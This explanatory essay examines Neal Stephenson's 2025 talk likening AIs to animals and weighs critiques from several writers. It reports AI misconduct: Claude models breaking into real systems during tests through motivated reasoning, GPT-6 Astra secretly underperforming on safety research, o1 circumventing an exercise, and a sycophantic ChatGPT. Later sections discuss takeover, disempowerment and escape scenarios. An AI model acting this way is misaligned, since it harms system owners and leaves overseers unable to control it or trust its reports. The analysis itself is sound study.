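# Neal Stephenson's "Remarks on AI from NZ": AIs as new creatures in a shared ecosystem

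## What Stephenson said, and where he said it

*Remarks on AI from NZ* is a short essay by the American novelist Neal Stephenson about how people might live alongside artificial intelligence. It is the text of a talk he gave in New Zealand in May 2025. He compares AI systems to animals, some of which pay close attention to people while others have no idea people exist. He hopes competition among AIs will keep any one of them from dominating, and says his main worry for now is that people will lose the abilities they hand over to machines.

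Stephenson writes science fiction and historical novels, and people who build technology read him closely. *Snow Crash* (1992) introduced the word "metaverse". *The Diamond Age* (1995) features the Young Lady's Illustrated Primer, an interactive book that teaches a girl and adapts to her as she grows. In *A tip from Neal Stephenson*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) remarked that a lot of people in AI were taking inspiration from the Primer. He was passing on old advice that Stephenson had given a reader who wanted to build one: "Kids need to get answers from humans who love them". Stephenson also has a stake in the industry. Ball, in *Interviewing Epic Games Founder/CEO Tim Sweeney and Author/Entrepreneur Neal Stephenson*, introduces him as a co-founder of Whenere, an AI storytelling platform.

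Stephenson is modest about his reputation as a prophet. In *Neal Stephenson on History, Spycraft, and American-Soviet Parallels*, an October 2024 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he credited it to generous readers. He told the host, economist Tyler Cowen, that a science fiction novel contains many vaguely described inventions and people forget the ones that never arrive.

Stephenson gave the New Zealand talk at a private event, where the organizers had asked him to open a panel discussion on AI by speaking for ten minutes. They wanted big-picture thinking rather than a reaction to that month's news, so he offered a few ideas to get people talking. He said he wasn't really qualified to make weighty pronouncements on the subject.

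The event ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear at a meeting as long as they don't reveal who said it. Stephenson read the rule more strictly. He felt free to repeat his own words, but not to name the other participants or repeat theirs, so his published text leaves out what the rest of the panel thought of his ideas. He posted that text, lightly edited, to his Substack newsletter the following week, and the newsletter's archive dates it 15 May 2025.

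### Hydrogen bombs and watch dials

Stephenson begins by saying that, for the average person, AI means large language models such as those behind ChatGPT, which train on huge amounts of text to produce text. He compares them to the hydrogen bomb tests of the 1950s in the South Pacific, which he calls his hosts' back yard.

Stephenson compares AI to nuclear weapons to make a point about publicity, whereas people who make the comparison usually mean to warn of a catastrophe. Hiroshima came as a complete surprise to the public, although physicists had discovered the neutron in 1932 and had been looking for uses of nuclear processes for decades. During the arms race that followed, the explosions were so spectacular that they seemed to be the only use of the science. Yet x-rays, cancer treatments and watch dials that glowed in the dark already existed and were more useful and less frightening.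 On this view, a graphic artist who expects AI to wipe out his or her career is like someone staring at a photograph of a mushroom cloud. The dread is reasonable, but the artist may not know about AI's quieter and more beneficial uses.

Stephenson doesn't say what those quieter uses of AI are. The watch dials are an awkward example of harmless technology, because the radium paint poisoned many of the factory workers who applied it.

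The comparison comes from his other work. He was partway through writing Bomb Light, a series of novels about the physics and politics that led to the atomic bomb, and had told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that the story really gets going in about 1932, the year the neutron was discovered. He was interested in the period when only a few people in the world understood what was coming. The second volume, *D: Heavy Water*, came out on 13 October 2026. In *When Technology Outruns Its Institutions*, Rose (2026) reports on a public conversation with him that day, which kept returning to how people control a technology as it advances.

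### Animals on three axes

Stephenson next points out that people who wonder what it would be like to share the world with nonhuman intelligences have always done so, because they live among animals. This idea shapes the essay. He grants that ranking animals as less intelligent than people is usually not wrong, but he prefers to think of them as having different sorts of intelligence, because they evolved to do different things. Ravens do a great deal with very small brains. Sheepdogs herd sheep better than any human, and bats find their way in the dark by ear.

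He then suggests three scales, or axes, for comparing these intelligences:

- how much people matter to the animal;
- how far it has a theory of the human mind, meaning an ability to work out what people think, feel or want;
- how dangerous it is, or what capacity it has to harm people.

The table shows where Stephenson places each animal on each scale. A cell is blank where he gives no placement. The entries for bears and hornets, and the one on how well lapdogs understand people, come from a slightly later passage about AI.

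| Animal | How much people matter to it | How well it understands human minds | How dangerous it is to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragonfly | Hardly at all; probably unaware of people | | |
| Deep-sea octopus | Hardly at all; may never come within miles of a person | | |
| Hornet swarm | Not at all; unaware of people | | Can do harm through many small stings |
| Crow, raven | Midway; recognizes individual people | | |
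| Wolf | | Poorly; sees people as edible but risky | |
| Cow, sheep | A lot; depends on people for food and protection | | |
| Horse | A lot, but can survive in the wild | | Can maim or kill by accident |
| Dog | A lot, but some breeds can survive alone | Very well | |
| Lapdog | Completely; would die within minutes in the wild | Very well | |
| Bear, other big predators | | | Can kill with ease, and on purpose |

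Stephenson doesn't place any animal on all three scales, and none of his animals is both dangerous and good at reading people. The first scale also changes meaning partway along. At the dragonfly's end, "mattering" is about whether the animal notices people, and at the lapdog's end it is about whether the animal could live without them. The two usually go together in his examples, but his eyelash mites, which come up later, depend on people without noticing them.

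Stephenson says humans have managed to hold a stable position among all these creatures, though "it hasn't always been a cakewalk", and that this may give people a way to picture a future with AIs. He compares ChatGPT and similar models to lapdogs, acutely tuned in to humans and there to make life easier for them. He mentions that one such model had just been heavily criticized for flattering its users (presumably the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew at the end of April 2025). Speaking as someone who was then using AI software in a project of his own, he finds these AIs the least interesting.

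He expects the sheepdogs, AIs that do useful things people can't do for themselves, to matter more in the long run. He also expects raven-like AIs, which know about people but basically don't care about them, and dragonfly-like AIs, which don't know people exist.

Stephenson also thinks AIs could harm people in different ways. An AI might hurt people by accident, as a horse does when it crushes someone against a wall. It might do so deliberately, like a bear, or with no awareness of people at all, like hornets in a stinging frenzy. Even an AI that is indifferent to people might therefore do a lot of harm.

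Stephenson never quite calls AIs a new species. His words are "intelligences" and "ecosystem", and he uses "species" for humans or the natural world. "AIs as new creatures" is a fair summary of what he describes, but it is not a quotation, and he qualifies the description with a "maybe" and a "perhaps".

### Competition, then dependence

Stephenson suggests that people might respond to the dangerous kinds of AI by training AIs to fight other AIs, which could keep a healthy balance in the new ecosystem. He takes some hope from nature, where competition stops any one species from dominating completely. Even *Tyrannosaurus rex* had to worry about the horns of *Triceratops*, as well as parasites and food shortages.

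Stephenson says that if he had the time and knew more about how AIs work, he would build AIs whose only purpose was to prey on existing ones. They would feed the existing AIs bogus data, cut off their power and discourage their investors. The last two are attacks on the companies that run the models. He denies any malice and says he believes that everything should have to compete, and that a varied, competitive ecosystem is healthier than one where somebody rears "a potential superpredator" in a sealed dish and meets its every need. He drops the idea almost at once because probably nobody in the room could carry it out.

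So he asks what policy makers could do in the near term, which leads to what seems to be his most serious point. He cites the media theorist Marshall McLuhan's idea that every augmentation is also an amputation, meaning that a tool that extends an ability also weakens the ability it replaces. Stephenson first heard this about twenty years earlier from a Stanford computer scientist speaking to a room full of experts, who could be expected to remember it when they adopted new labor-saving tools. Now billions of people have suddenly acquired far stronger augmentations, and he calls this "the main thing I worry about currently as far as AI is concerned".

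His evidence comes from reading conversations among teachers, who report that students use ChatGPT for everything and learn nothing as a result. He fears that at least one generation will become like the Eloi, the pampered and helpless people of H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, who depend on technology they don't understand and couldn't rebuild. He then reverses his own joke and wonders who the lapdog really is in a world full of powerful AIs.

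He proposes making students sit examinations in supervised classrooms and write their answers by hand on blank paper. Because schools used to do this, he sees no obstacles except institutional inertia and parents who don't want their children seriously challenged. Five weeks later, on 18 June, he gave a talk to AI researchers in San Francisco, which Stephenson (2025) published as *Emerson, AI, and The Force*. He still thought that pencil and paper were the only fair test, but he called even that impractical because many students never really learned to write by hand. He also noted how much work it would add for overstretched teachers.

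Stephenson ends the New Zealand talk by connecting its two halves. He argues that humans can keep their place in a competitive ecosystem of intelligences only if they are fit competitors themselves, which for him means keeping their distance from seductive augmentations.

### The eyelash mites

The essay's best-known image came up in the discussion after the talk. Stephenson calls it "a little digression" and reports it because it seemed to get people's attention.

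Stephenson says that if AIs turn out to be everything their most fervent believers expect, humans might end up in the position of eyelash mites. These tiny mites live at the base of human eyelashes and eat dead skin cells. They generally do no damage and may even do a little good. Most people don't know about the mites, which eat without knowing that people exist. Stephenson supposes that the mites' ancestors once lived independently and that natural selection produced this arrangement over millions of years. Humans in the mites' position would live on scraps that vastly more powerful AIs produce and discard without noticing, and they would be "not just subsisting, but thriving".

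Stephenson says only that this is one way things might go if AIs become so powerful. He does not say that they will.

The mites also fit badly with the rest of the essay. They belong at both ends of his first scale, because they depend entirely on people to survive but aren't aware of them. Like the Eloi, the mites live off something they don't understand and couldn't replace. Stephenson treats that as a calamity for students but a rather good outcome for humanity. The mites don't compete with anyone either, although he had just told the room that humans must. He doesn't try to reconcile any of this, and perhaps we shouldn't expect him to in a panel discussion.

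### What he had said before

Stephenson had long been unenthusiastic about AI. *Neil Stephenson on the singularity*, by the blogger apenwarr (2012), quotes an answer he gave in 2004 about the singularity, the supposed point at which machine intelligence advances beyond human control. He sided with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who argued that software was too bad for faster hardware to matter much. Stephenson added that without good software, a powerful computer was just "a really complicated space heater".

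By March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, his complaint was about art. CoinDesk's *Neal Stephenson Says AI-Generated ChatGPT Is ‘Simply Not Interesting’* (2023) reported that he granted that AI's value depends on how people use it, but found its creative output "simply not interesting". In his view, someone reading a novel communes with the person who made thousands of small decisions while writing it, and there is no such person when an algorithm produces the text.

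He repeated this to Cowen on Conversations with Tyler in October 2024, and added that anyone who can generate one such book can generate a million more, so their value falls to zero. He also complained that language models got arithmetic wrong with complete confidence. That was fair at the time but is badly out of date now.

Cowen then asked whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at everything, might arrive without anyone much noticing or caring. People would have cheap extra IQ in their pockets and the world would carry on. "Sure," said Stephenson, who thought the idea a promising start for a science fiction novel. But he doubted that IQ is so important, given how many clever people fell for nonsense in the twentieth century.

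In Cowen's version, people don't notice the AI, which is a tool in the background. In the later scenario with the mites, people and AIs don't notice each other, and the people are in the background. There was little sign of the worry about dependence in these earlier remarks. In 2024 Stephenson doubted chatbots as teachers because few people he knew used them to learn anything.

### What readers took from it

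Most people who shared the essay picked out one part of it. Willison (2025) was among the first, with a blog post on 18 May that quoted only the passage about McLuhan and the Eloi. Another link blog picked out the sentence about the hydrogen bomb tests.

The next day, Toohey (2025) led with the mites in *Could advanced AI turn us into eyelash mites?* and presented them as a future of "irrelevance", Toohey's own word and a gloomier one than Stephenson's "thriving". The Boing Boing version of the piece also describes humanity as already "breeding" mental weaklings, whereas Stephenson said that we may end up with a generation of them.

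*From Animals to AI*, on the Apple news site TidBITS, explains the three axes carefully but leaves out the predator AIs and the students. One reader replied to warn against "zoomorphism", arguing that AI improves through better chips, not survival of the fittest.

The technology news site The Register emphasized the fighting. According to its headline, which appears in facts.dev's *Hackernews posts about Neal Stephenson*, Stephenson wants "AIs fighting AIs so those most fit to live with us survive". The first half is accurate, but the second half goes beyond the essay. There, the fighting is meant to keep AIs in check, and Stephenson never claims that it would breed the ones that suit people best. Briefly's *Sci-fi author Neal Stephenson wants AIs fighting AIs*, a summary of the same article, places the competition "in a controlled setting". That is nearly the reverse of his view, because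 he thought a sealed and comfortable setting would produce a superpredator.

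## Whether AI systems are enough like animals for the comparison to hold

How closely AIs have to resemble animals depends on what Stephenson uses the comparison for. He can sort AIs by how they treat people even if they have little in common with animals, but his hope that competition will keep AIs in check needs a much closer resemblance, because competition among animals depends on their breeding, varying and starving.

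The comparison with animals is useful for sorting AI systems, because it makes it natural to ask what a particular system is good at and what its makers built it to do. Animals have different kinds of abilities, and a bat isn't on its way to becoming a sheepdog. People often talk about AI as if there were a single ladder of intelligence, with insects near the bottom and humans some way up, which leaves them asking only when machines will climb past humans.

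Stephenson's axes also separate understanding people from caring about them. The two are easy to confuse because dogs do both, but an AI might understand people very well without caring what happens to them. His examples of horses and hornets, which can hurt people without ill will, help show that a machine isn't safe just because it has none.

### A virus, a species and a cell

William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor who founded several biotechnology companies, takes the biology much further. His *A New Form Of Life* (2026) argues that AI is literally alive. He counts something as living if it reproduces, produces variants, selects among them and uses energy from its environment to do so. He doesn't require carbon, cells or the capacity for pain, and he thinks AI systems already qualify.

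The usual objection to calling AI alive is that it depends on hardware and electricity that people supply. Haseltine answers with the example of a virus. A chemist can make a viral genome from ordinary chemicals, and it does nothing on its own. Inside a cell, it causes the cell's machinery to copy it, sometimes with errors, and the fitter variants survive. He concludes that dependence doesn't disqualify anything from being alive, since viruses need cells and people need a planet with an atmosphere, just as AI needs data centers.

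That seems right about dependence, but viruses and language models differ in how they multiply. A viral genome carries the instructions for getting itself copied, and its variants come from copying errors. A language model is a file that engineers copy exactly when they want to run another one, and they make new variants by training them. An AI agent with the right access might copy its own files, but today's models don't spread that way. If AI does pass Haseltine's tests, it resembles dogs more than viruses, because people choose which models to copy, much as they choose which dogs to breed.

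Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, says people should think of future superintelligent AI, meaning AI that outdoes humans at everything, as a new biological species and not merely as a tool. He said this in an interview with the science communicator Brian Keating, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом* (2026). He defines a species as something that can maintain its complexity and copy itself, which he thinks AI can clearly do. He also imagines robots that clear land, build factories and make more robots. As present-day evidence, he cites the behavior of AI agents in a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By his account, the agents detected one another in chats, cooperated, suspected each other of cheating and came into conflict.

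The robot factories would be strong evidence for the comparison with animals if anyone built them. The quarrelling agents are weaker evidence, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people cooperating and accusing each other of cheating.

In *Our Eukaryotic Moment*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) centers a rival picture on that human inheritance. He points out that language models grew out of a vast collection of books, forums, code and jokes, and that they now work inside human networks. He denies that they arrived from outside, as a new animal might arrive on an island. His analogy is the complex cell, which emerged about two billion years ago after a bacterium settled permanently inside another cell and became the mitochondrion, the part that supplies energy. In it, people are the mitochondria and AI is the nucleus, where the cell keeps its genes. He offers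 this as a way of seeing the situation and doesn't say whether such an arrangement would be good or bad.

Unlike Stephenson's horse, which can jump the fence and live wild, Rao's mitochondrion can't live outside its cell. If Rao is right, people and AIs are becoming parts of one thing, and it makes little sense to hope that they will compete. We can't tell from biology which picture is correct, because each writer had many organisms to choose from and picked one that suits what he already expects from AI.

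### The case for ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would drop the comparison with animals. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the two computer scientists object that both utopians and doomsayers treat AI as "akin to a separate species". They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so they don't use the word to mean minor.

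Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence is poorly defined as a comparison between species and can't be measured on a single scale. Stephenson would accept this, and he takes it as a reason to look at many kinds of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor instead look at power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools, so they think the fair comparison is between an AI and people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI is more intelligent.

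They also think people can control AI without having to either trust it completely or check every decision. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, give it access only to what its task requires, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. People can confine animals too, but they can't inspect an animal's plans or switch it off.

Their remaining objection is that treating AI as a species makes it the agent of its own future and leaves out the people who decide what to do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make this central to their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where they say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They also say that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. This is a fair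 criticism of Stephenson's axes, which leave out ownership even though dogs, for example, usually have owners.

The TidBITS reader who warned against zoomorphism suggested in the same comment that AI may be the next in a line of electronic media running from the telegraph to the internet, and that people will have to learn a completely new set of skills to use it.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor maintained that their framework would hold even if AI began improving its own capabilities. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He isn't very worried about that, and he doubts that any one achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of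 work. Still, his 2026 position is more conditional than the 2025 one, and the species picture might turn out to be the better one if such a discontinuity occurred.

An incident in 2026 also counts against the claim that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. Claude, Anthropic's AI, broke into strangers' computer systems while it was still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they recommend sensible limits on access, and that the testers had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

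### Lifeless numbers and busy agents

An engineer working on AI in Silicon Valley raised a blunter objection in the comments under Stephenson's essay. The engineer called today's AIs "mounds of lifeless floating point numbers" that twitch when people pass electricity through them, like the frogs' legs in Luigi Galvani's eighteenth-century experiments, and then lie still. The engineer found it "really quite unclear" how such systems could lead to AIs that respond to evolutionary pressure. Models improve in regular patterns, called scaling laws, as developers add data and computing power, but the engineer argued that this won't produce such AIs any more than a very accurate weather forecasting system would turn into a rain cloud.

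A model is still a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it. But developers now routinely run models as agents. A program calls the model repeatedly, lets it use tools and feeds it the results, so each output leads to the next. An agent can work towards a goal through many steps, and in the Claude incidents those steps led into other people's computers. Haseltine's virus is also a good counterexample, because a strand of nucleic acid on a laboratory bench is just as lifeless as a model's file.

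The engineer's doubt about evolution has held up better. The agents of 2026 can act, but that doesn't mean they breed or struggle to survive. A kind of selection does occur, because companies keep the models that do well with customers and in tests and withdraw the ones that don't. But it works through people's decisions and favors whatever those people reward.

The engineer still predicted "runaway evolutionary processes" of some kind at the end of the comment, and was more frightened of people equipped with AI than of AI alone. Someone with long experience and an AI assistant would always have at least a slight advantage over a less experienced competitor, and that advantage would compound. In this account, the creatures competing in the ecosystem are companies and workers, which is easier to believe than competition between models.

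### The axis that isn't there

None of Stephenson's three axes measures how capable a creature is. Danger is a poor substitute, because a swarm of hornets can kill a person but can't outwit people who want to remove its nest.

This is a serious omission, because people hold their place among animals largely by being more capable. They build fences, breed the animals they like and shoot the ones they don't. Stephenson calls this position stable, but he is describing it from the perspective of the dominant species. Living alongside humans was much less stable for the moa, the giant flightless birds that human settlers hunted to extinction in New Zealand, where he was speaking.

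Stephenson had a decent reason for leaving capability out, since a scale of it looks a lot like the ladder he was trying to get rid of. But the scale could measure how reliably a creature gets its way when people are trying to stop it, rather than intelligence in general. Every animal he mentions, including bears, would rank below humans on that scale, so living with them gives people no experience of living beside something that ranks above them. His eyelash mite comparison does describe that situation, but only by putting people in the mites' place, with AIs that are "infinitely smarter and more powerful". Tegmark also puts people in the animals' place when he compares their possible future to that of horses, which humans keep because they are useful or likeable, and ants, which humans destroy when they get in the way.

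The dispute between "species" and "technology" depends in large part on relative capability, which Stephenson's axes can't express. Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of power would fill that gap, and they would give humans the advantage. If people using AI remain more powerful than any AI acting without them, our history with animals is a reasonable guide to the future. Otherwise, that history is still informative, but mostly about what it is like to be in the animals' position.

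### Three real systems

The table places three real AI systems on Stephenson's axes to make the axes easier to judge. One is GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that did weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. The placements are rough because nobody has measured these systems on those axes.

| System | How much people matter to it | How well it understands people | How dangerous it is | Nearest animal |
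|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering ChatGPT model of spring 2025 | A great deal; it aims to please | Well enough to know what they like to hear | More than it looks | Lapdog |
| Claude in the security tests | Less than the task it was given | Probably well | Broke into real systems | Part horse, part sheepdog |
| GPT-6 Astra on safety research | Hard to say | Probably well | Indirectly, by weakening safety work | None |

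The ChatGPT model is the best fit, and the likeness extends to its origins. OpenAI traced the flattery partly to training that rewarded answers users had marked with a thumbs-up, which is not far from how breeders produce an agreeable dog. But Stephenson thought of lapdogs as harmless and rather dull. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor list the harmful effects of flattering models among the social consequences of AI that surprised most observers. These effects include "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that chatbot conversations seem to feed. None of Stephenson's animals hurts people by being too attentive to them, though his axes have room for such a creature, high on all three.

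Claude is harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but in most of those transcripts the model can't have had any chance to break into anything.

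The wrong information doesn't seem to explain everything. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also mentioned a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude model took unauthorized actions even though the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

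In pursuing a narrow task, the AI system seems like a sheepdog that rounds up the neighbor's flock because somebody left the gate open, and in doing damage without malice, it seems like a horse. But neither animal explains its motivated reasoning. A horse may not notice a person between it and the wall, but it doesn't notice the person and then find reasons to believe that nobody is there.

GPT-6 Astra resembles no animal on Stephenson's list, because it held back on its work and hid that it was doing so. A sheepdog that behaved this way would herd the sheep a little worse than it could and let the farmer think it was trying. Stephenson's axes cover neither behavior. An open refusal would have been easier to handle, because a farmer can plan around a dog that won't work.

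Astra is more like a disgruntled employee than an animal, and Claude is more like a person who talks themselves into things than a horse. This is perhaps unsurprising, since these systems learned so much of what they know from human writing.

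## Whether people would be safe among more capable AIs

Stephenson has two hopes for people living among more capable AIs. The AIs might ignore people and still leave them plenty to live on, as people do for the mites in their eyelashes. Or the AIs might compete with one another, so that none ever becomes dominant.

Stephenson's aside about the mites amounts to an argument that people in the mites' position would do well if the AIs kept leaving behind things people need and had no reason to clear people away.

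### How well the mites are doing

Stephenson says mites and humans have found an arrangement that "works so well for both of them" that neither notices the other. This is mostly true for humans. According to *Human Follicular Mites* (Smith, Manzano-Marín et al., 2022), more than 90% of people probably carry such mites. The species studied in the paper, *Demodex folliculorum*, is harmless to most people, although some develop a disease associated with it.

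The mites have done less well. Smith and colleagues sequenced the species' genome and found 9,707 protein-coding genes, the fewest then known in arthropods and their close relatives. The mites have lost 236 gene families that all the related mites in the comparison still have. A single muscle cell works each segment of their legs. They lack a gene for making melatonin, a hormone that helps animals keep time, and may rely on their host's supply. They no longer leave their host, and they spread mainly from mother to child.

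Smith and colleagues attribute this to the mites' sheltered life. Natural selection normally weeds out damage to the genes an animal needs, but the mites needed fewer genes, so damage built up and genes disappeared. Some of the lost genes repaired DNA, and the mites also inbreed heavily, so harmful mutations may now accumulate until the species dies out. The evidence for this extinction is much weaker than the evidence for gene loss. It is a conjecture based partly on what happens to bacteria that live inside other organisms, and the genome came from mites on one person's face.

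It would take a very long time for people to lose genes as the mites have. But people could become just as dependent, and dependence leaves the mites exposed to whatever their host does. *Third Generation Genome Sequencing of the Endobacterium Corynebacterium kroppenstedtii subsp. demodicis* (Steegmüller, Walch and colleagues, 2026) lists cosmetics among the harsh conditions the mites face, along with ultraviolet light and varying saltiness, and suggests that a bacterium inside the mites may help them cope. People use cosmetics without thinking about the mites, and an AI that gave people as little thought could do them much more harm through its routine operations.

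The mites also had a long time to adapt. According to *Complete mitochondrial genomes of the human follicle mites* (2014), species of *Demodex* live on 11 of the 18 orders of placental mammals and three of the seven orders of marsupials, which suggests that mites and mammals have evolved together since ancient times. Natural selection adapted the mites to what mammals leave behind. People would need the AIs' waste to suit the bodies they already have, but data centers mostly give off heat.

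### A very small share of the sunlight

Even if the leftovers were suitable, the AIs might want the resources that people already live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AIs for many years, argues this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He is responding to people who think such AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

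Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a shell of energy collectors. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight would mean giving up that fraction of the energy the AI could collect. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who he says has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he has no reason to pay. Without a gap, Earth would get only infrared from the shell. The AI's operations would produce enormous quantities of this infrared as a by-product, but no crop could grow on it.

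Yudkowsky also doesn't expect people to buy their sunlight through trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does, yet trade cuts Freedonia's working time from 26 hours to 25 and Sylvania's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. Horses could still do useful work after the car arrived, but owners sent many to the glue factory because the work no longer paid for their hay. An AI could probably get more from using Earth's sunlight itself than from anything people could offer in exchange.

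It isn't obvious that an AI would want so much energy. Yudkowsky answers that if a company's AI went off to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training an AI on increasingly hard problems makes it more persistent. His example is OpenAI's o1, which found a way around a broken security exercise in 2024 and got the answer anyway. The Claude break-ins of 2026 are better evidence, because those models kept going even into systems that belonged to other people. But persistence at a task doesn't by itself show that an AI would want all of the Sun's energy.

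Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds a danger that the mites don't face, since they can't create a rival to their host. People who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. An AI could therefore have a reason to get rid of people even if it had no use for anything they own.

Both writers are arguing about an AI that doesn't care about people. Yudkowsky says so explicitly, and points out that if an AI did care, keeping people alive would be easy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together would need 800 gigawatts, far less than Earth receives as sunlight.

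Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, took up this point in a comment under Soares's post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. With so little to gain, even a faint preference for keeping people alive or for getting rid of them would decide what it did. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano saw many ways for an AI to end up caring slightly about the civilization that made it. He still thought an AI takeover had something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people, though this is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky's view.

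Soares replied that an AI might well care a little about something like humans, but could satisfy that preference by building an improved version of them. People who love nature might likewise redesign it to suit their tastes. This seems a fair warning that "caring slightly" can mean many things. But Christiano's argument only requires that a small part of the AI's preferences favor the people who already exist, and neither he nor Soares has a way to measure how likely that is.

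If Christiano is right, people may survive, but unlike eyelash mites, which need only our skin, they would depend on an AI that knew about them and was willing to use a small amount of resources to keep them alive. Such an AI would have to be some distance from the dragonfly on Stephenson's first axis.

### When the economy no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could end up living on leftovers even if no one builds a shell around the Sun and no AI plots to take power. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human participation. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because many strangers are paid to supply it, with money the buyer usually earned by working. About 60% of US national income goes to labor.

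If AIs can do the work better and more cheaply, the money spent on wages stops going to workers unless somebody redistributes it. Companies that insist on keeping people in charge lose business to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens than one that needs them to work, pay taxes and fight.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever while their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink towards nothing. This is the closest parallel in the literature to Stephenson's thriving mites. In "absolute disempowerment", AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities, although the economy as a whole is booming. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend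 on systems they neither understand nor influence.

The first outcome could turn into the second. Stephenson's mites are safe from this because their host can't decide to stop growing skin, but an economy can stop producing things once they are no longer profitable.

One reasonable objection is that retired people already live on other people's work, often comfortably, and that people wouldn't lose their votes or savings on the day their labor stopped being useful. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make votes a weaker defense. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far. The claim that people couldn't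 organize in time to keep their share is weaker, because it rests on an argument about incentives and has no close precedent.

### Predators and accountable rivals

Stephenson's other hope depends on AIs hindering each other. He would have his predator AIs attack existing models regardless of how those models treated people.

The science fiction writer David Brin has a more developed plan for rival AIs. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complains that nearly all experts picture AI in one of three forms: a slave to some corporation, a blob that spreads everywhere, or a single all-powerful machine like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. He thinks all three lead to disaster and proposes a fourth, in which AIs are separate individuals that others can hold responsible for what they do.

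In *Ah, the Unabomber*, Brin starts from competition, as Stephenson does, and calls it the most creative force in the universe. But the competition he admires has rules. He credits the success of modern societies to "reciprocal accountability", in which people hold each other to account, so they don't have to trust a king or a priest to behave well. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?*, he wants AIs of many designs to compete fairly and check each other in the same way.

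Only Brin's scheme gives an AI a reason to treat people well, because the rivals in it would penalize an AI for misbehaving, while Stephenson's predators would penalize it just for existing. Brin's scheme also needs much more to work, including rules, someone to judge whether an AI has broken them, and a penalty the AI would want to avoid.

Stephenson and Brin agree that sealing AIs away is a mistake, but for different reasons. Stephenson thinks a comfortable, protected AI might grow too strong. Brin (2026), in *AIlien Minds*, says that isolation creates incentives for escape. He was responding to news that customers could run Google's Gemini on a server with no outside connection. He argues that if some isolated AIs eventually get out, they will become the ancestors of all later AIs, so people should reward AIs for becoming accountable individuals. This is a good argument against relying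 on isolation forever but a poor one against using it at all, because an AI has to get out and copy itself before it can have any descendants.

One of Brin's readers raised a more basic problem in a comment. A person has one body, but an AI may not run on any particular machine, and if it isn't an individual, the reader wrote, Brin's solution may not apply. Suppose a thousand copies of a model are working and one commits fraud. Switching off that copy would barely affect the model, and switching off all of them would punish 999 that did nothing wrong. A court could fine the company that owns the model, as courts already fine companies, but then people would be holding other people to account.

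### What competition rewards

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that much of the danger comes from competition. He says natural selection can happen without breeding, as long as individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI models meet all three conditions, since developers build new models on the designs of successful old ones.

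Hendrycks calls an AI's behavior "selfish" if it helps the AI spread at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends it. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on this argument, even counts helping people build more intelligent but harder-to-understand AIs as selfish, because that reduces human control.

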